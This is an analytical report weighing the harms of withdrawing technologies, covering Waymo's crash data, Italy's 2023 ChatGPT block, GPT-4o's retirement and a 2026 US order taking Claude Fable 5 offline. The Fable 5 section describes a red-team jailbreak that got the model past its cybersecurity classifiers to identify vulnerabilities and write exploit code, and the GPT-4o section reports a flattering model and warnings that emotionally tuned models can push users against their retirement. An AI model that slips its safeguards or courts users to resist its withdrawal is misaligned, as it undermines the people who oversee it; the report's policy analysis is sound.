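When a regulator takes driverless cars off the road, some of their passengers will travel with human drivers instead, and human drivers also injure people. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The estimate covers 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

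If the 841 injury crashes avoided are 82% of those human drivers would have had, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. That is 38 injury crashes per 10 million miles for human drivers and 7 for Waymo. If comparable human drivers took over every withdrawn mile, there would be about 5.6 times as many injury crashes on those miles.

This assumes that human drivers replace every mile, but some passengers would take a train or stay home. Driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers, and someone who drives their own car instead does not replace those miles. The table shows how much this matters.

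| Share of 10 million withdrawn miles that human drivers replace | Injury crashes | Compared with leaving Waymo in service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 5.6 times as many |
| 60% | 23 | 3.3 times as many |
| 18% | 7 | The same |

On Waymo's figures, a withdrawal would therefore increase injuries unless more than four-fifths of the miles were not driven at all or were replaced by a very safe form of travel. The calculation also assumes that the replacement drivers are as safe as those in Waymo's comparison, though a sober professional may be safer and a tired passenger driving home at night may be less safe.

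The estimate is the company's own, but an independent study found a similar reduction in injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes and the results for each city. The last column uses the same calculation as before and assumes that human drivers would drive every mile instead.

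| IIHS comparison | Waymo's crash rate | Crashes if human drivers took over |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, all four cities | 81% lower | 5.3 times as many |
| All reportable crashes, all four cities | 68% lower | 3.1 times as many |
| Phoenix, reportable crashes | 76% lower | 4.2 times as many |
| Los Angeles, reportable crashes | 71% lower | 3.4 times as many |
| San Francisco, reportable crashes | 35% lower | 1.5 times as many |
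| Austin, reportable crashes | 4% higher | About the same |

The Austin figure rests on a small sample. Even the overall result comes from only 64 driverless crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The 81% figure may also overstate Waymo's safety, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But people never report about half of all crashes to the police, so it is hard to know how often human drivers crash.

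These results make a strong case against suspending Waymo's whole service because its cars drove into closed lanes. If human drivers replaced the whole service, injury crashes would fall only if the fault added more than 31 of them per 10 million miles, and the recorded incursions had caused none. But a simple count treats a bruised passenger the same as a car driving into a road crew, so the DMV could reasonably worry about the fault more than the injury record suggests.

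The case against the freeway ban is much weaker. Waymo carried no passengers and ran no empty driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study period (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the study cannot show whether its cars are safer than human drivers there. Some freeway trips will also move to city streets in Waymo cars rather than to human drivers. The DMV restricted the part of the service where it had seen a repeated fault and where there was no independent evidence of a safety benefit.

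IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available, according to Carrier Management (2026). Cruise's investigators noted that its cars had driven more than five million miles before injuring a pedestrian, but that figure alone is not enough to compare them with human drivers on the same streets. A company that wants a regulator to count the harm from whatever replaces its product needs to publish both its crashes and its mileage before a dispute begins.

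## ChatGPT in Italy and GPT-4o: what users did when a model was taken away

In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority, the Garante. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back when paying subscribers protested, and retired it the following February. Both episodes offer evidence on *d*, the disruption a withdrawal causes. In Italy the average loss was modest, but programmers relied on AI far less then than they do now. Most users had already stopped using GPT-4o, but a small group valued it enough to campaign for it.

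### The Garante's order

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, signed an urgent order against OpenAI. In the press release that VareseNews (2023) reprinted, the Garante objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. It also objected that the company had not told people what it did with their data.

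The Garante issued the order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That article lets an authority limit how a company processes personal data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It had little choice but to block them, because a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type.

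The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante set nine conditions and agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users in Italy before they used the service;
- let people object to the use of their data, and have false information about them corrected or erased;
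- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- ask users in Italy their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

OpenAI could meet the other two conditions, a plan for proper age checks and a public information campaign, after ChatGPT returned. It met the first seven in time, and Italians regained access on 28 April. In its decision, the regulator did not discuss what users were losing in the meantime.

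In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The law firm ADVANT Nctm lists the alleged violations, which included failing to report the data breach and to run the information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the ruling was based on a procedural point about cross-border enforcement. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so it did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

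The Garante achieved far more with the block than with the fine. OpenAI changed its practices within a month, while ChatGPT was offline in Italy. The fine came more than 20 months after the order, and a court overturned it.

### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

The block took effect suddenly in Italy and did not apply in neighbouring countries, which made it a useful natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France on GitHub, a site that hosts code and keeps a public record of work on open projects. They measured how Italian activity changed after the block and subtracted the change in the other two countries, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all three equally.

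"The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology" reported that the output of software developers in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. That figure is based on a narrow measure, the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation released a finished version of some software on a given day. It fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. The sample contained about 960 such users in Italy, so the drop amounts to roughly 23 missing releases over two days. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no clear change, and neither did the work of users without an organisation.

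Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way into an anonymous network, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers lost time setting up these tools and that output recovered once the tools worked. The searches are consistent with that explanation, but the data cannot link a particular programmer's search to a missing release.

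A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days before and after the block. They found no significant change in overall output, but Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day.

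Less experienced programmers even seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they could not recognise, and cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. ChatGPT may also have distracted the novices.

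*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, with eight before the ChatGPT block, four during it and four after. During the block, the total number of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code fell by 6.4% in Italy. Italian users averaged about six of these contributions a week, so the drop was roughly one fewer per user every two and a half weeks. Italian users also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. After ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more than before the block.

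In this study the less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Both results could be right if novices worked harder for a few days and then got stuck on problems they could not solve alone. The gain in the shorter study fits that explanation, since it peaked after two days and then shrank. But the gain was only weakly significant on some measures, so it may have been partly chance. The 6.4% figure is the better guide for a withdrawal that lasts weeks.

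The 6.4% fall is still an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) raises this problem with the earlier research, along with the use of VPNs and how short the block was. If a quarter of Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT regularly, the average would mean that each of them lost about 26%. The true figure would be higher still, because some kept access through VPNs. However, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that the order did not affect, so they had not lost all their AI help.

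Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the block, with smaller and newer companies hit hardest. Four weeks without a chatbot cannot explain a gap that large, since a company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it lost a whole month's profit. Investors may have expected the block to last, or feared more rules. If so, the Garante could have narrowed the gap by publishing its conditions for ChatGPT's return with its order instead of 12 days later.

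### What outages add

Since 2023 researchers have also studied AI service outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that US share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. The study used eight outages from 2023 that lasted about two hours on average, according to Singapore Management University. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6%. These studies show that people were using ChatGPT to trade, but investors may lose nothing by trading less for two hours.

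In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) comes closer to measuring lost work. Wu compiled records of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers and compared them with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs make trades, so Wu could study the building of software separately from its use.

The table gives the estimated effect of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI. The last column converts each day's change into days of normal releases.

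| Day | Traders releasing a new program, compared with usual | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| One day later | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | +0.23 |
| Total | | −0.62 |

An outage lasting a third of a day therefore reduced releases by about 0.6 of a day's worth, even after some catching up. The true figure for the first day could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.92, and the dip on the second day could be chance. But the same traders' other blockchain programs showed no such fall, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

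Programs that were already running kept trading as normal, because they have to act within milliseconds and can't wait for a language model to respond over the internet. So when people use a model to build things, withdrawing it delays new work without affecting finished work. But a customer service system that uses a hosted model to write every reply would stop at once.

Releases also fell by about a third during hours when OpenAI was the only provider studied, although rival models were usually available, so evidently not all developers switch within hours. Many can reasonably wait out an outage because they expect the service back the same day. A withdrawal with no end date gives them more reason to switch, so outage studies may overstate the daily loss from a long withdrawal that people can adapt to. They also leave out the effort and expense of moving to another model permanently.

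### How much more a withdrawal would cost now

In 2023 programmers typically pasted questions into ChatGPT and copied back the answers. Coding agents now write and test whole programs. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated in February that one such agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of GitHub code changes.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates how much AI coding tools add to output, using data on more than 100,000 developers. With autonomous agents included, the tools raised code changes by a cumulative 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. If developers lost all these tools and went back to their old pace, code changes would fall by 64% and projects by a third. Even the fall in projects would be about five times the fall in Italy, though the measures differ.

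A developer who lost one model would normally still have others, so the actual fall should be much smaller. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) looked at upgrades to the models in Claude Code and at the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5. If its title is right, people who switch to a slightly older model may lose less than test scores suggest. However, counts of finished work can miss a change in how difficult that work is.

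Some people may also have lost the ability to work at their old pace. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants postponed or dropped tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and underestimated how long things would take. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and another participant adjusted her schedule or worked overtime.

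The break had benefits too. Several participants felt that their work was more their own, and two found that colleagues gave better help than a model did. But they had volunteered, and they knew the break would end after four days. One said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Studies like this miss the people for whom the timing is worst, but an actual withdrawal would affect them too.

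### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

Users lost little the first time OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o. When the company rolled back the April 2025 update that had made the model more flattering, users got back the version they had been using a few days earlier. That version still had a reputation for pleasing people, and some users had become attached to it.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

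On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. By then it had made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

GPT-4o's return in August had in effect created a transition period of about six months, which gave users time to move and OpenAI time to improve the substitute, much as the FDA's two-year timetable did for Baxter's infusion pumps. But *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI retired the substitute, GPT-5.1, on 11 March 2026, so anyone who had moved to it on GPT-4o's last day had to move again 26 days later.

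It is hard to say why protest worked the first time and failed the second. By February users had been warned, the alternatives were better, and fewer people still used GPT-4o. In August OpenAI also had little reason to refuse, because it could switch the model back on and was not claiming that it was dangerous. A developer that withdrew a model for safety reasons could face the same commercial pressure to restore it.

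### Who bore the loss

GPT-4o's retirement affected many people, even though only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and 0.1% of every 100 million is 100,000 people. The share was also higher among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If 5% of users paid and the 0.1% figure covered all users, about 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o each day.

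Usage also doesn't measure how much each person loses. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would pay $50 a month to keep the old model, and that the other 999 would pay 2 cents each on average. The one user loses $50 a month and the others lose about $20 combined, so 0.1% of users suffer over 70% of the harm, and a developer that looked only at usage would miss most of the harm.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found emotional attachment in 402 (27%). In 93 posts, users described both emotional attachment to the model and dependence on it for work. Some had spent a long time building their working methods around GPT-4o, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for.

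*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of about 57,000 posts by theme. Two themes, users' experiences of GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI, together made up 30%. Another was how OpenAI handled the change, including the notice period, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. A developer can improve all three without keeping the old model forever.

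Losing the model could be severely distressing for users who were attached to it. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments on the August switch, one Japanese user compared the old model to a friend and wrote of crying all morning. Withdrawing an AI model can therefore cause something like grief, which has no obvious counterpart in the grounding of an aircraft. Because these posts come from people who chose to speak up, they cannot show how common such distress was.

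### Whether attachment is a reason to remove a model

OpenAI's retirement notice cited usage and better replacements, not safety, but others have argued for removing GPT-4o on safety grounds. A model tuned to please users may endorse a bad plan or a false belief, as the April 2025 update did. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, users' attachment is itself a hazard because it makes a faulty model harder to withdraw.

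Users' protests over losing GPT-4o are not enough to show that it harmed them, because people also campaign to keep old software and discontinued foods. The paper interprets #Keep4o as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. But nearly three-quarters of the posts in the smaller study showed no sign of attachment, and some gave ordinary business reasons. Treating every protester as a victim of the model would give a developer an excuse to ignore complaints about a poor replacement.

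There is better evidence that heavy use of AI can reduce contact with other people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. Those who gave up AI for two weeks felt less lonely and interacted more with other people. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the benefit did not depend on their treating it as a companion.

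However, the experiment accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support would probably have refused, and might have reacted quite differently to losing access. A break may therefore leave a typical user slightly better off but a few users much worse off.

Attachment can therefore raise both the harm from leaving a model in use and the disruption from removing it. Doctors faced a similar problem with Philips' breathing machines, because stopping suddenly could be worse for some patients than continuing. Some GPT-4o users described it as a substitute for a therapist. If a developer thinks such dependence is dangerous, it has a strong reason to reduce the dependence gradually and direct people to other help before withdrawing the model, unless the model poses a more urgent danger.

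After removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it available to software developers through its API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were making their own replacements before the deadline. Like the Italians who searched for VPNs, the people who most wanted the model had the most reason to find a way around its removal. If OpenAI had meant to protect these users, it would have needed to restrict the API as well.

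## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a government order takes a model offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Fable 5 users had a few hours' notice at most, compared with the 15 days OpenAI gave before it finally retired GPT-4o. Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

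The order was the first time the US government had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Officials acted on a report of a flaw that Anthropic considered trivial, and no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before attackers found the same flaws. By late May, partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

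Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

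A jailbreak is a way round such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks nearly everything the safeguards block. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers first.

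### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

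An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, without any details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own staff. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

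Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that evening that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m. the requests began to fail, with an error message in which Anthropic told users to switch to Opus 4.8. Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, revoked access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The withdrawal took nine hours from the 1 p.m. call and less than five from the letter.

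### A grave flaw or a trivial one

White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest official account in posts on X, reported by Tom's Hardware. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix it or pull the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Anonymous officials added details in Axios and in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic disputed nearly all of these claims.

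| Question | Officials | Anthropic, or sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | The full cyber abilities of Mythos | A few minor vulnerabilities that were already known |
| Could other models do the same? | Other models fell short of Mythos, so they were not a comparable threat | Yes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| What did officials tell the company? | They asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | It heard the evidence only by word of mouth, and the letter gave no details |
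| Did it refuse? | Yes, and it did not take the problem seriously | It never refused to fix anything |

The two sides may partly be describing the same conversation. Anthropic later needed about two weeks to develop and test a fix that satisfied the government, so if it had only 90 minutes to "fix it or pull it", its only option was to pull the model. It did not do that until it received the letter. It could have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it investigated, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

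Anthropic has published better evidence on the flaw itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, so this evidence is not independent, but officials do not appear to have published any tests that contradict it.

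The disagreement also reflects two ways of deciding when to restrict a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between asking whether a model adds to what attackers can already do and acting whenever it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic argued on the first basis, and the officials seem to have reasoned more on the second.

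Comparing *h* with *d* + *s* favours *h*. If an attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no harm from this technique. The order makes sense only if officials thought the technique was a sign that someone would soon get Fable 5 to do what only Mythos could. That was a reasonable worry, given the UK institute's progress. Hoefer adds that waiting for proof may mean acting too late, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

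That argument applies best to open-weight models. Anthropic could still cut off a hosted model within hours if a more serious jailbreak appeared, but it could not undo attacks that had already happened or take back what rivals had learned from the model's answers.

Officials could also have gathered more evidence quickly. Anthropic had already checked other models by the evening of 12 June, so Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could probably have repeated the check over the weekend. Anthropic also kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Searching that traffic might have shown whether anyone outside Amazon was using the technique.

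The order also covered Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, so the jailbreak does not explain its inclusion. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials also worried about Mythos because they suspected one of these organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

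### An export order for a model that stayed on its servers

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, can use these letters to privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

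Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals of every country and did not say which military-intelligence use he meant. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Four members of the House asked in a letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires.

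There is a more basic problem. A user in London who asks Fable 5 a question sends text to a server and gets text back, while the weights stay where they are. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, but the company has to "release" the technology or its source code. The essay gives three reasons to doubt that answering a prompt is a release:

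- In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.
- The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules allow a similar risk, that users will reconstruct source code from object code.

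Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible. He thought the rules clearly covered the model's weights, but a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people the company needed to fix the flaw. He thought the model's answers offered a better legal basis, because the rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. To justify a ban on all foreign access, however, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers.

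Rozenshtein also doubted that remote access was an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of US technology, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such use. He wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers, which weakens the theory he found most promising. Given what is now known, the Harvard essay's doubts seem stronger. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

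Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The company dropped the case once access returned, and no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

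A legally weak order can still give a government strong leverage if the company has to obey before a court can hear the case. Anthropic also had reasons not to fight the order. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the administration could have deterred investors (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Other developers noticed the order. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for showing new models to the government (S&P Global, 2026).

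### What users lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had had access to it for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX while airlines could still manage without it, and Fable 5 was at an even earlier stage of adoption.

Most users also had a good substitute. Opus 4.8 stayed available at half the price, and Fable 5's lead over it was largest on long, complex tasks. In early testing, for example, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to convert a huge codebase in a day, a job it thought would have taken a team more than two months. Customers in the middle of such work lost the most. Willison's log shows that a program that requested Fable 5 by name got an error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. Unless its developer had built in a fallback, the program would have stopped working until somebody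 changed the setting.

Legion claimed that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off*. It is hard to see how a company could become so dependent in three days. Legion may have been building a product that only the newest model could run, in which case Opus 4.8 would have been little help.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter from computer security specialists asking for the order to be reversed. It had about 100 signatures within days and nearly 150 by 16 June (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while attackers could still use other tools (The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*).

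The letter probably overstates the immediate loss. Fable 5 already passed many security requests to Opus 4.8, so its withdrawal made little difference to that work. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, but they had been finding serious vulnerabilities at a rate of 10,000 a month before it existed. They should still have had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said that all its other models were unaffected, and Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as only comparable to that model or somewhat stronger. If all their work had stopped for the two weeks until 26 June, they would have found about 4,700 fewer vulnerabilities at that rate, so the true loss was probably a small fraction of that number.

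The signatories had a better argument about the precedent. Finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. If developers expect the government to shut down any model that can find flaws, they have good reason to block defensive work as well.

Foreign customers also worried mainly about the future. In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the British law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that the US government could withdraw a model from every foreign user at a few hours' notice over a purely American dispute. It advised companies to arrange alternatives and check their contracts, since most contracts let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations. The European Commission told Reuters that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Decoder reported that European experts called the episode a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond, partly because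 Europe lacks large data centres and the power to run them.

Mishcon de Reya also criticised Anthropic, arguing that the company could not call its model uniquely dangerous and then dismiss the jailbreak as something any public model could match. But both claims can be true, because Mythos may well be uniquely dangerous without its safeguards, while one narrow way around them gives access to very little of its dangerous capability.

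### Whether officials weighed the disruption

There is little sign that they did before issuing the order. Kessler told the House committee that BIS had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", which concerns only the danger. He confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said none was required. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the 90-minute deadline came on Friday afternoon, so any government assessment of Amazon's report must have been quick.

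Officials recognised that the shutdown was harmful. Sacks wrote within days, when the model was already off, that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible". If Anthropic's source is right, officials had asked for both models to come down before they sent the letter, so cutting off US users was not an accident of the law's wording.

Narrower measures were available. Officials could have let the US organisations they had already approved keep Mythos 5, which is roughly what they did two weeks later. They could also have asked Anthropic to pass more coding requests to Opus 4.8 until Anthropic had a proper fix, which would have annoyed programmers but left Fable 5 running for everyone else. That would have required officials to trust Anthropic to carry it out, and a senior official told FOX Business that the company's response had damaged that trust. California's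 regulator had a similar problem trusting Cruise.

The government had allowed far more time when it was the customer. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Yet Hegseth allowed six months for it to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Trump's post, which WFMD quotes, also promised a "Six Month phase out period" for agencies such as the Defense Department. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that the military went on using Claude in the conflict with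 Iran during that time.

Some of the difference makes sense, because the military had built Claude into its operations while the public had barely started using Fable 5. The Pentagon was also objecting to contract terms, not to a flaw that a hacker might exploit that week. Still, the six months show that officials understood the value of a transition period when their own work depended on the product.

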